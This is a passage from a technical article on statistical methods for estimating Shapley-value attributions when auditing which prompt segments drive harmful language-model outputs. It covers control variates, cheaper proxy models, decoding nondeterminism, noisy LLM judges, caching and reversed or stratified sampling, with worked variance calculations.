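where m is the number of scored coalitions and h is a proxy. The surprise is that h is there even when nobody chose one. In KernelSHAP it is the best-fitting linear function.

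A linear proxy doesn't help KernelSHAP when the baseline is fixed, as it is when the auditor deletes prompt segments. KernelSHAP computes a linear function's Shapley values exactly, so the proxy's estimate has no error to use as a correction. ControlSHAP's linear proxy helped because the method replaced removed features with random values that depended on the remaining features. With a fixed baseline, a useful proxy has to capture how segments interact.

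The same formula suggests drawing more coalitions of the sizes where the proxy is worst. The method in that paper, EASE, uses a fifth of the budget for a pilot sample to find those sizes, then samples them more heavily and cross-fits as Regression MSR does. On artificial functions of 40 features, EASE beat Regression MSR with the same kind of linear proxy. Its advantage was largest when single features and pairs accounted for a quarter of the variation in the function's effects, and smaller when they accounted for three quarters.

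On real problems, EASE's gains were largest for image patches and for valuing training data by state. On three tabular datasets it was only slightly better than Regression MSR, presumably because a simple proxy already explained most of the variation. In the same paper, a richer proxy fell behind the simple one as the number of features grew and the budget per feature shrank. This suggests using a simple proxy when the prompt is long and the budget is limited.

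In *ShapleIG*, Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) choose each coalition after seeing the earlier answers. Their proxy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of every unscored coalition and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. At every step, the method picks the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. They tested it on 15 problems with 8 to 101 features and at most 512 queries. It was the most accurate overall, and other methods overtook it only briefly.

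That budget is attractive for auditing an expensive model, but the method is not well suited to independent reruns. Its estimates are exact if the auditor scores every coalition but can be biased otherwise. The stated uncertainty also depends on the Gaussian process describing the target reasonably well. Two auditors who start from the same assumptions may choose similar coalitions and make similar mistakes. An auditor could get an unbiased estimate, though a somewhat less accurate one, by reserving some queries for a random sample and using it to correct the Gaussian process.

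### Replacing an explanation with a smaller model's

An auditor who can't afford thousands of replies from the target may be able to afford them from a smaller language model. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an explanation of a small model's answers could replace an explanation of a large model's. They used 12 models, which ranged from half a billion parameters to DeepSeek V3's 685 billion and of which GPT-4o was the most expensive. They explained each model's answers with KernelSHAP and LIME, using 1,000 altered inputs each time.

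They screen the small model in two stages. The first happens once per task and uses up to 50 inputs on which the two models give the same answer. Each explanation includes a simple formula that predicts a model's answers to altered versions of the input. An explanation's fidelity is how accurately its formula predicts the large model's answers. The small model passes if, with 99% confidence, its explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the large model's. In the second stage, the auditor checks whether the two models agree on each new input and, if they don't, pays for an explanation from the large one.

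According to the paper's summary, small models that passed kept over 90% of the fidelity and cut the cost by 88.2%. With GPT-4o as the target, the average saving was 89% for the sentiment of film reviews and 71% for multiple-choice exam questions. On average, 98.9% of the first stage's approvals were correct.

One of their tests comes close to an audit. They added corrupted examples to GPT-4o's prompt until its accuracy on film-review sentiment fell below 80%, then deleted every example with a negative attribution. The small model's attributions were nearly as good as GPT-4o's own for choosing what to delete from the prompt. Accuracy rose to 94.0% with the small model's attributions and 94.2% with GPT-4o's, compared with 87.1% when they deleted examples at random.

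An audit report makes a stronger claim because it quantifies each feature's share of the harm. Two explanations can predict a model's answers about equally well and still assign different shares to the features. More queries won't fix that, since they only bring the estimate closer to the small model's Shapley values. Auditors who use the same small model can therefore get attributions that match to three decimal places but are wrong.

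### Using the smaller model only as a correction

A control variate uses the small model in a different way, and can work even when the small model's explanation would be badly misleading. Suppose a small model gives the same mildly toxic reply as the target when the prompt contains only the topic. The reply scores 0.2, and adding the plea for politeness doesn't change the small model's score. When the prompt contains both the angry persona and the topic, the small model refuses to answer and scores 0. Its Shapley values are −0.1 for the persona, 0.1 for the topic and 0 for the plea. An auditor who reported these values as an explanation of the target would be claiming that the angry persona made the reply less toxic.

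As a control variate, this model is as good as g. The persona contributes −0.2 to its score in the three orders where the topic comes before the persona. In the other three, the persona has no effect on this model or the target. The correlation is −0.96, the best multiplier is −2.33, and the correction removes 92% of the variance. The second stage of screening would have rejected this model because it refuses the full prompt and the target doesn't.

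The multiplier c has to be estimated from the data here. Fixing c at 1, as Regression MSR does, would apply the correction in the wrong direction and nearly double the variance, from 0.0589 to 0.116.

Some refusals make a model useless as a proxy. If it refuses every prompt that names an ethnic group and also scores zero on all other prompts, its score never changes. Its estimate then has no sampling error, so it can't be used to correct the error in the audited model's estimate, whatever the multiplier.

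### What the extra queries cost

When a proxy's Shapley values are unknown, as the small model's are, the auditor has to estimate them from a separate, larger sample, which may take more compute than the proxy saves.

Suppose the auditor runs m orders through both models and continues with the small model alone until it has done N orders in total. The estimate is

T − c(P − P_N),

where T and P come from the m shared orders and P_N comes from all N. With the best c, its variance is

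σ² [ (1 − ρ²)/m + ρ²/N ].

The first part is the variation that the small model can't explain, and the second is the uncertainty about its own Shapley value. If one order on the small model costs a fraction w of an order on the target, the total cost is m + wN. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when m is proportional to √(1 − ρ²) and N is proportional to ρ/√w, taking ρ as positive. Substituting these into the variance, and dividing by what the same money would achieve if the auditor spent it all on the target, leaves

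(√(1 − ρ²) + √w ρ)².

Benjamin Peherstorfer, Karen Willcox and Max Gunzburger derived this kind of split for engineering simulations, where the method goes by the name of multifidelity Monte Carlo. Below 1 the small model helps, and above 1 the auditor would have done better without it:

| Correlation ρ | Small model free | Costs 1% as much | Costs 10% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
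| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Suppose the budget covers 1,000 orders on the target. If the small model has a correlation of 0.9 with the target and costs 1% as much per order, the best plan runs about 829 orders on the target and 17,100 on the small model. This leaves 28% of the variance that would remain if the whole budget went to the target. If the correlation is 0.5 and the small model costs 10% as much, even the best split leaves 5% more variance than ignoring the small model.

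Setting the formula equal to 1 shows that the small model saves money only if the correlation ρ exceeds 2√w/(1 + w). That threshold is 0.20 if the small model costs 1% as much as the large one and 0.57 if it costs 10% as much. In the price list that Liu, Yu and colleagues compiled, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cost about 3% as much as GPT-4o per input token and 1.4% as much per output token. At 3%, ρ would have to exceed about 0.34. The real threshold is somewhat higher because a toxicity classifier also has to score every reply, which costs the same for both models.

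With few enough segments, the auditor can compute the small model's Shapley values exactly instead of estimating them. Twelve segments have 4,096 coalitions. If scoring a coalition on the small model costs 1% as much as a reply from the target, scoring all of them costs about as much as 41 target replies.

For longer prompts, an auditor might combine the two approaches by fitting trees to thousands of replies from the small model. The trees' Shapley values can be computed exactly, so the auditor needs no second sample. Because the fitting uses none of the target's replies, all of them can go toward the correction without cross-fitting. The benefit then depends on how well the trees correlate with the target, and they will copy the small model imperfectly.

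### How well do small models track large ones?

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured correlations of this kind for a different purpose. They wanted to estimate how often people prefer one language model's replies to another's without paying people to judge every pair. They had small reward models, which score how good a reply is, judge all the pairs, had people judge a random subset, and combined the two sets of judgments with a control variate. If the reward model's judgments cost next to nothing, this method saves a fraction ρ² of the human judgments.

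| Judge supplying the control variate | Human judgments saved, Chatbot Arena | Human judgments saved, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| the same, after further training | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| the same, after further training | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

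The further training used human judgments of replies from models other than the one under test. It nearly tripled Skywork's saving on Chatbot Arena. The predicted savings matched those measured in 1,000 repeats of the evaluation on resampled data. The same judges gave badly wrong win rates when used without human judgments, so here too a proxy that was a poor substitute for the real measurement was still usable as a correction.

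These savings are modest. Even 24.8% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5, and the untrained judges' correlations were roughly 0.24 to 0.35. Zhou and colleagues also used small reward models as proxies for GPT-4's judgments instead of people's, which is closer to an auditor using a small model to reduce calls to a large one. That saved between 13.5% and 22.8% of GPT-4's judgments. Under the multifidelity formula, the best of those savings drops to 14% if the small model costs 1% as much as the large one, and becomes a 6% loss if it costs 10% as much.

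An attribution depends on a different correlation. The judges had to agree across pairs of replies, whereas a proxy has to respond like the target when segments are added to or removed from a single prompt. Two models that process language similarly might do far better at that. The fidelity results of Liu, Yu and colleagues point in this direction, though fidelity isn't the correlation an auditor needs.

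Neither paper measured harmful outputs. The small-model experiments used sentiment, exam questions, short factual answers and fake news, tasks where the right answer is the same for a model of any size. With a harmful prompt, the output depends heavily on when each model refuses, and developers train their models to refuse at different points. A small model's output might turn toxic several segments earlier than a large one's, or never. The refusal example shows that such a difference can either leave the correction unharmed or ruin it, depending on which coalitions trigger the difference.

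So the auditor has to rely on a pilot run for the prompt in question, and 50 orders are enough to decide only the easy cases. If the pilot correlation is 0.9, the true correlation is very probably above 0.8, and the small model is worth using at any price in the table. If the pilot correlation is 0.5, the true one could be between about 0.26 and 0.68. A model at 1% of the cost would still save money across that whole range, but at 10% the auditor couldn't tell whether it would save or lose money.

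## How much does the method help when the model answers at random?

So far, each coalition in the three-segment prompt has had one fixed toxicity score. But a deployed language model can give different replies to the same prompt, so the score of a single reply is random. A proxy that is independent of this decoding noise can't correct for it. If each score comes from one reply that a judge marks harmful or harmless, the control variate that removed 92.5% of the variance with fixed scores removes only 22%.

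### Why the same prompt gets different replies

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the software favors the most likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, which should make the reply repeatable.

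Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different replies to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traced the problem mainly to server load. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the order of the additions depends on the batch size, so the same prompt can get slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then changes too. Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 replies to one prompt from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. With software that keeps the order of additions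 fixed for every batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes another cause of varying replies, which remains even when the server handles one request at a time. Servers save their computations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, and reused computations can lead to a different reply than fresh ones. Many coalitions begin with the same segments, so the order in which an auditor sends them might affect the replies.

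*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical shifts were negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with are therefore probably among the most affected.

The operator of a server can remove the numerical differences, but this slows the server down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a deterministic mode. This mode also accepts a seed for each request, so replies are repeatable above temperature zero too. *CoRun* (2026) makes replies repeatable with 15 to 324% more throughput than software that fixes the order of additions for every batch size. But according to *LLM-42* (2026), operators use deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification, so an auditor using a public API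 should expect some noise.

Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero makes replies repeatable but not necessarily representative. Suppose one in five replies to the topic alone is toxic. With a fixed seed, the auditor gets a toxic reply every time or never, and at temperature zero the reply may well be harmless. Either setting changes the value function by replacing the probability of 0.2 with a 0 or a 1.

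### Splitting the variance

Let v(S) now be the probability that a reply to coalition S is harmful. The auditor draws one reply per query, and a judge marks it 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The expected mark is v(S), so permutation sampling stays unbiased. But each mark has variance v(S)(1 − v(S)), and each marginal contribution needs two marks, whose variances add.

| Orders | Probability before A | Probability after A | Decoding noise |
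|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C; A, C, B; C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| B, C, A; C, B, A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 |

Over the six orders, the decoding noise averages (0.32 + 0.40 + 0.40)/6 = 0.187. The choice of coalitions contributes 0.059, as before, so the variance of a single contribution is 0.246, about three quarters of which comes from decoding noise.

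The proxy g depends only on which segments are present, so it is uncorrelated with the randomness in individual replies. Its covariance with the target is therefore still 0.0583, and the best multiplier is still 0.933. It removes 0.054 of the variance, the same as without noise, and leaves 0.191. Even a perfect proxy based only on the segments would remove just the full 0.059, or 24% of the variance.

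In general, if σ² is the variance from the choice of coalitions and d is the average decoding noise, the control variate removes a share

ρ² × σ² / (σ² + d)

of the total, where ρ is the correlation the auditor would find without decoding noise.

Decoding noise makes a large difference when an audit has to rank two close features, A and B. If the gap between them is 0.02 and there is no decoding noise, the proxy would cut the orders needed per feature from 1,132 to 86. With decoding noise and one yes-or-no mark per query, it would cut them only from 4,717 to 3,671.

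Yes-or-no marks are the worst case because no score between 0 and 1 with the same average has a larger variance. If the auditor used a graded toxicity score with half the standard deviation for every coalition, d would fall to 0.047 and the control variate would remove 52%. Grading replies on a scale may therefore help more than improving the proxy, but it also changes what v measures.

In a pilot run, decoding noise also lowers the correlation between the proxy's and the target's contributions from 0.96 to 0.47, which might lead an auditor to discard an excellent proxy and search for a better one. Drawing two replies per coalition in the pilot avoids this mistake. The auditor can then estimate the noise variance of a single mark as half the average squared difference between the paired marks, and so tell how much of the variance a better proxy could still remove. If the proxy is also a language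 model that answers at random, its noise lowers the correlation further.

### The larger percentage is the worse purchase

One remedy is to draw several replies for each coalition and average their marks. With ten replies, the noise falls from 0.187 to 0.019, and the same proxy removes 70% of the variance instead of 22%. But each order then takes 20 queries instead of two. To compare plans that use the same number of queries, the last two columns show each variance multiplied by the number of replies per coalition.

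| Replies per coalition | Without proxy | With proxy | Removed | Without proxy, equal queries | With proxy, equal queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.246 | 0.191 | 22% | 0.246 | 0.191 |
| 10 | 0.078 | 0.023 | 70% | 0.776 | 0.231 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.006 | 90% | 6.08 | 0.63 |

At the same cost, ten replies per coalition with the proxy leave a variance of 0.231, which is 21% more than one reply with the proxy and only slightly less than one reply without it. The proxy's 70% reduction is large only because the variance with ten replies and no proxy is 0.776. An auditor who repeats each coalition ten times explores a tenth as many orders, which raises the variance, and the proxy then removes most of that increase.

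Sampling new orders reduces both the coalition variance and the decoding noise, while repeating replies for the same coalition reduces only the decoding noise. For the same number of queries, the variance with r replies per coalition is r × (coalition variance left by the proxy) + d, where d is the decoding noise, so it is lowest at r = 1. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule for benchmarks, showing that a fixed number of replies gives the least variable average score when each reply answers a different question, as long as there are enough questions.

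The rule assumes that every reply takes the same amount of compute. If the server can read a long prompt once and write several replies to it, a repeat takes less compute than a new coalition. When reading the prompt takes as much compute as writing one reply, the best plan with the proxy is six or seven replies per coalition. This lowers the variance by 35% compared with one reply per coalition at the same total compute. Without the proxy, the best number is only about two, because too much coalition variance remains.

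An audit can also get more from each reply by using it for several features. Suppose it has 600 replies for the three segments. If permutation sampling uses separate orders for each segment, it gets 100 orders per segment and, with the proxy, a standard error of 0.044 for A. Regression MSR's correction step uses every reply for all three segments, and its standard error is 0.027 with the same proxy g and all coalitions equally likely.

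### What a noisy estimate converges to

Fresh replies make the estimates more variable, but two auditors who draw them still estimate the same quantity. Heese, Mücke and colleagues (2023) prove in *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions* that the expected Shapley values of a noisy game are the ordinary Shapley values of a noise-free one. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of scores, so averaging over the noise before or after computing it gives the same result. The noise-free game can therefore be one where each coalition's score is its mean over all possible replies.

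This average includes any systematic error in the scoring. If a judge scores replies 0.05 too high on average whenever the prompt names the ethnic group, segment B's Shapley value rises by 0.05. Sampling more replies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error.

Heese and colleagues also split the variance into parts from the coalitions and the noise, plus a term for any correlation between them. In their experiment, the features were the 12 inputs of a linear regression, and v was the share of the outcome's variation that the model explained. They added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each score, which adds 0.0002 to the variance of every marginal contribution. The largest variance from the coalitions for any feature was 0.000046, so even a perfect noise-free proxy could remove only 19% of that feature's total variance, and less for the other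 eleven. The experiment shows that noise can dominate, but because they chose the noise level, it doesn't show how often this happens.

Witter and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the scores in their tests of Regression MSR. The tree version gave the best results, often by several orders of magnitude, and its lead was largest when the noise was small. They call it particularly resilient to noise. This pattern fits the variance split, because learned trees can remove most of the variation between coalitions, but that variation makes up a smaller share of the total as the noise grows.

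Noise also makes cross-fitting more important, because a flexible proxy can learn the random outcomes of the replies used to fit it.

### Saving one reply per coalition

In llmSHAP, Naudot and colleagues consider a different way to deal with random replies. The auditor saves the first reply to each coalition and reuses it whenever the calculation needs that coalition again. This caching turns v into a fixed function, so all the usual Shapley properties hold for it, including the correct total. It also reduces the number of queries for an exact calculation with ten features from 10,240 to 1,024.

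If the auditor instead draws a new reply each time, the shares generally don't add up. In the order B, A, C, the auditor needs a reply to the topic alone twice, for the end point of B's contribution and for the starting point of A's. If one draw is toxic and the other harmless, their marks don't cancel, and the total for that order is off by one. Averaging several replies per coalition reduces the discrepancy but, as Naudot and colleagues point out, doesn't guarantee an exact sum.

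One experiment used GPT-4.1 mini at a temperature of 0.2 to suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, with each symptom as a feature. A coalition's score was the similarity between the model's answer to that subset of symptoms and its answer to the full list, measured by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. Across different numbers of symptoms, cached attributions were closer to the uncached Shapley values than those from two approximations that required less computation. The uncached values were noisy, and the experiment didn't measure harm or test whether two auditors with separate caches would agree.

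The shares for the three-segment prompt could differ greatly from one set of saved marks to another. In the most likely set of eight marks, which has a probability of 31%, the replies to AB and ABC are toxic and the other six are harmless. The shares are then 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. If the single reply to the full prompt is harmless instead, the shares become 0.17, 0.17 and −0.33. Both sets of shares pass the check on the total, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

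Over all possible caches, A's share averages the correct 0.233, but its standard deviation is 0.231. Sampling more orders doesn't reduce that error, because every order uses the same saved replies. A control variate only makes the estimate converge faster to the value implied by the cache. The reported standard error can shrink toward zero while the real error stays the same. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model seem "less stochastic" than it is in use.

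A compromise is to reuse saved replies within each order and generate new ones for the next. Each order's contributions then add up to its last mark minus its first. These totals average out to v(all) − v(none), and using more orders reduces the decoding noise.

When there are few features, the auditor can also build several complete caches. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, use this approach to divide the value of a trained model among people who supply random samples of data. They treat each draw of the data as a separate game with its own Shapley values and report the mean and variance across games. For the three-segment prompt, 100 independent caches would take 800 replies and give each segment a standard error of 0.023. If the auditor samples orders within each cache instead of calculating the values exactly, the spread between caches also includes that sampling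 error.

### When the judge is noisy too

A language model acting as a judge can give the same reply different scores. Evidence on how much the scores vary is mixed. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle images and text, had its judge score identical outputs three times and found very small standard deviations for most models. In the study of document summaries, however, grading three times halved the variance. If the gradings were independent, about three quarters of the original variance came from the grader.

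Different judges disagree more. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge replies to about 350 prompts. The judges were more reliable on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance, where Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by rating most replies unsafe. Judges also changed their verdicts when the researchers reworded a reply without changing its meaning. This is a particular problem for attributions, because removing a segment such as the angry persona can change a reply's tone as well as its content. If a judge's verdict depends on tone, the persona will get credit for harm even when it changed only the reply's style.

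Zhu and colleagues measured several of these sources of variation together. Five language models answered general questions and scored one another's answers out of ten. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance between judges' average scores was 0.339, compared with 0.076 between repeated answers to the same question. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated variance between repeated answers was zero. Decoding noise may therefore be much smaller in some audits than in the three-segment example. However, the judges scored the quality of answers to ordinary questions, not the harm in answers to prompts that a model sometimes refuses.

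Sampling more replies doesn't reduce the differences between judges. A constant difference does cancel out of every marginal contribution if the same judge scores both coalitions, so an auditor who rotates judges should change judges only between orders. If one judge scores 0.1 too high and another 0.1 too low, picking one at random for each reply would add 0.02 to the variance of each contribution.

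A judge's reactions to particular content don't cancel out across reruns. If one auditor's judge is stricter about replies that mention ethnic groups, segment B will get a larger share in every rerun with that judge. A second auditor with a more lenient judge is estimating a different Shapley value, and the gap will remain no matter how many replies both auditors draw.

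## When is there no usable proxy, and what can an auditor do then?

Decoding noise limits how much variance any proxy can remove, but a proxy can fail even when the target model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. It may have the wrong form for the estimator, miss effects that involve many features, or depend on slopes that don't reflect a jump in the score. An auditor with few queries may be unable to fit one. The auditor can usually find out from a short pilot run whether a proxy is worth using and, if it isn't, can reduce or eliminate sampling variance in other ways.

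### Additive proxies under permutation sampling

An additive proxy gives every feature a fixed number and adds up the numbers of the features that are present:

g(S) = Σ bⱼ, summed over the features j in S.

A list of toxicity scores for individual words works this way, and so does a first-order Taylor expansion. When feature i joins a coalition, the proxy changes by

g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S) = bᵢ,

whatever else S contains. With a fixed baseline, the proxy's estimate is therefore bᵢ in every sample, and bᵢ is also its exact Shapley value. The error P − P* is always zero, so the correction never changes anything, however well the word list predicts toxicity.

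An auditor without an additive proxy loses little, because permutation sampling already gets the additive part of the target right. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) left linear models out of its experiments because a single permutation gives their exact Shapley values. With a fixed baseline, all the sampling variance comes from interactions between features, so an additive proxy, which has no interactions, can't reduce it. ControlSHAP's linear proxy could help only because the baseline was random.

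Additive proxies do help estimators that weight whole scores, such as the one inside Regression MSR, because these have sampling error even when the target is additive. For example, one proxy for the three-segment prompt assigns 0.2 to the angry persona (A), 0.4 to the topic (B) and 0 to the plea for politeness (C). When all eight coalitions are equally likely to be drawn, this proxy lowers the variance of a single draw for A from 0.452 to 0.097. Under permutation sampling, A's variance is 0.0589 with or without the proxy.

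### Harm that needs many features at once

Some prompts may cause harm only when several parts appear together, such as a role-play frame, a false credential and a request split into innocent-looking steps. Suppose the harm score is 1 when k particular features are all present and 0 otherwise, and the proxy consists of pairwise effects.

Let T be the marginal contribution of one of the k features. It is 1 if the other k − 1 features all come earlier in the order, and 0 otherwise. The feature comes last among the k with probability 1/k, so T has variance (k − 1)/k².

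The proxy adds the same amount for every pair of the k features. A feature that joins completes one pair with each of the others already there, so its contribution to the proxy is proportional to N, the number of the other k − 1 that come before it. N is equally likely to be any number from 0 to k − 1, which gives it a variance of (k² − 1)/12. Since T is 1 exactly when N = k − 1, the covariance is

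(k − 1)/k − (1/k) × (k − 1)/2 = (k − 1)/(2k).

The share of variance that the proxy removes is the squared covariance divided by the two variances:

ρ² = [(k − 1)/(2k)]² / [(k − 1)/k² × (k² − 1)/12] = 3/(k + 1).

Giving the pairs unequal weights doesn't help, because the k features are interchangeable. Adding pairs that involve other features doesn't help either, because those features' positions carry no further information about T once N is known.

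The last two columns show how many orders it takes to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the Shapley value, which is 1/k.

| Features that must occur together | Variance removed | Orders without proxy | Orders with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 200 | 50 |
| 5 | 50% | 400 | 200 |
| 10 | 27% | 900 | 655 |

It is unclear how often real models behave like the lower rows, but some evidence suggests that neural networks do so more than trees. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) compared their estimator, OddSHAP, with one that treats all effects of five or more features as zero. On most of the tree models they tested, that assumption caused no problems and the second estimator was more accurate. On DistilBERT, a small language model that judged the sentiment of 14-token film reviews, the second estimator's squared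 error was more than twice that of permutation sampling. They also confirmed that these effects of five or more features are negligible in the trees and highly active in the neural networks. The DistilBERT test involved sentiment rather than harm, but auditors should probably still test a pairwise proxy for a language model in a pilot before relying on it.

### Refusals and cutoffs

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least two of three warning signs, and the harm score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. If an applicant has all three, small changes to their record don't change the refusal, so every slope is zero and the Taylor proxy is flat. A larger change to any one feature doesn't change the refusal either, because removing one warning sign still leaves two.

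A pairwise proxy doesn't help here, even though removing two signs at once reveals a joint effect. A warning sign changes the decision only when exactly one of the other two comes before it. As N, the number of other signs before it, goes from 0 to 1 to 2, its contribution to the target goes 0, 1, 0, while its contribution to the proxy rises steadily. The covariance between these contributions is zero, so the proxy removes no variance. To help, it would need a term for the joint effect of all three signs.

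An input right beside a steep cutoff has the opposite problem. Let the probability of refusal be 1/(1 + e^(−20(z − 2))), where z is the number of warning signs on a continuous scale. At z = 2.05, the probability is 0.73 and the slope is 3.9. A linear expansion therefore predicts that removing one sign lowers the probability by 3.9, although it can fall by at most 0.73.

A lender's own auditor may be able to avoid the jump by explaining the log odds instead of the decision. The shares then describe the risk estimate rather than the refusal. An outsider who sees only a language model's refusals can't do this, but a learned tree proxy can at least represent a jump.

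### Too few queries to fit a proxy

A proxy that includes every single-segment and pairwise effect for n segments has n(n + 1)/2 numbers to fit, which is 55 for ten segments and 1,275 for fifty. By default, OddSHAP uses ten scored coalitions for every number it fits. At that ratio, the full pairwise proxy for fifty segments would require 12,750 replies.

OddSHAP needs fewer replies because it fits trees first and keeps only the largest effects they contain. Below ten replies per segment, or 500 for a fifty-segment prompt, it skips the regression and returns the trees' Shapley values uncorrected. Fumagalli and colleagues found that even with 10,000 scored coalitions, adding effects reduced the error at first but then increased it as the regression began to overfit.

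Cross-fitting removes the bias of a poorly fitted proxy, but not the variance it can add.

### Testing a proxy on a pilot sample

An auditor can check for all of these problems before the main run:

1. Draw 50 random orders. For each leading feature, compute its contributions to the target and to the proxy. If the auditor fitted the proxy to replies from the target, the pilot has to use different replies.
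2. Calculate the correlation r between the two sets of contributions. If the proxy's contributions never vary, it is additive and the test is over.
3. Put an interval around r. The usual 95% interval runs from tanh(atanh r − 1.96/√47) to tanh(atanh r + 1.96/√47), where 47 is the number of orders minus three.
4. Multiply r² by the number of orders planned for the main run. This is the predicted saving. Compare it with the cost of building and running the proxy, expressed in orders on the target model.

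Suppose r is 0.6, the plan is for 1,000 orders, and the proxy costs as much as 200 orders. The predicted saving is 360 orders, which looks like a good deal. But the interval for ρ runs from 0.39 to 0.75, so the saving could be anywhere from about 150 to 570 orders, and the proxy might not pay for itself. With 200 pilot orders and the same r, the interval would narrow to between 0.50 and 0.68. The saving would then be at least 250 orders. (The interval assumes roughly normal data, so it is only a guide when contributions take just a few values.)

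ControlSHAP's predicted savings closely matched the observed ones, which supports step 4. But Goldwasser and Hooker averaged each prediction over 50 runs of 1,000 coalitions, so a single small pilot will be less reliable.

An auditor who chooses the proxy after seeing the pilot should exclude the pilot orders from the corrected estimate, as with a multiplier estimated from a pilot. To still use those orders, the auditor can average the pilot's uncorrected estimate with the main run's estimate, using weights fixed beforehand. Both estimates are then unbiased, whatever the auditor decides after seeing the pilot.

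### Scoring every coalition of about ten segments

For a prompt, the best alternative is often to use fewer features. If the auditor groups the words into ten segments, there are 1,024 coalitions, and scoring all of them gives the exact Shapley values. This leaves no sampling variance for a control variate to reduce, and any decoding noise doesn't bias the estimate.

The same 1,024 replies would cover about 113 complete random orders. If each contribution had the same variance as segment A's (0.0589), sampling would leave a standard error of 0.023, whereas enumeration would leave none. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) describes exact computation as feasible only for small problems in which each score takes little compute, and ten segments is small. Fumagalli and Butler's team enumerated all 16,384 coalitions of their 14-token reviews to get exact values for comparison.

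Grouping segments changes the Shapley values. Merging the topic and the plea for politeness in the three-segment prompt leaves two features. The persona's Shapley value becomes (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2 instead of 0.233, and the merged segment gets 0.4, although its two parts previously totaled 0.367. The merged value also hides the plea's negative value. Two auditors who divide the same prompt differently will get different exact values, so they need to agree on the segments first, preferably before anyone has seen a result.

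### Reversing each order

When there are too many features to enumerate, the auditor can balance the random orders. The simplest way is to follow each random order with its reverse, a form of antithetic sampling. B then comes before A in exactly half of the sampled orders.

For segment A, the three possible pairs of an order and its reverse give average contributions of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Their variance is 0.0022, compared with 0.0294 for the average of two independent orders. Reversal removes 92.5% of the variance, the same share as the proxy g did, without needing a proxy. It also halves the variance for the plea for politeness, where g didn't help.

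Once each order is paired with its reverse, though, a proxy helps only if it captures effects among three or more features. Each other feature comes before A in exactly one of the two orders, so A's pairwise effects always contribute the same total, and a pairwise proxy is as useless as an additive one. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves that one order and its reverse give the exact answer whenever the target has no joint effects beyond pairs. KernelSHAP has an equivalent technique, which scores each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that this gives exactly the same values as fitting every pairwise effect, without having to fit them.

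Stratified sampling instead balances the feature's position in the order. The auditor draws the same number of contributions with the feature in first place, second place and so on, then averages them. The table compares the three methods for a prompt with ten segments, with the same number of contributions for each method. The shares for the pairwise proxy come from the derivation above, and a similar calculation gives the others.

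| Harm appears when | Pairwise proxy | Order plus reverse | Stratified by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 particular segments are present | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| 3 particular segments are present | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 particular segments are present | 50% | 25% | 63% |
| all 10 segments are present | 27% | 11% | 100% |
| at least 2 of 3 particular segments are present | 0% | variance doubles | 18% |

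The last row shows the lender's rule again. If exactly one of the other two segments comes before a given segment, the same is true in the reverse order, so the second contribution repeats the first. An auditor can check for this repetition in the pilot by also scoring the reverse of each order. If r′ is the correlation between a feature's contributions in an order and in its reverse, reversal multiplies the variance by 1 + r′. The value of r′ is −0.925 for segment A and 1 for the lender's rule.

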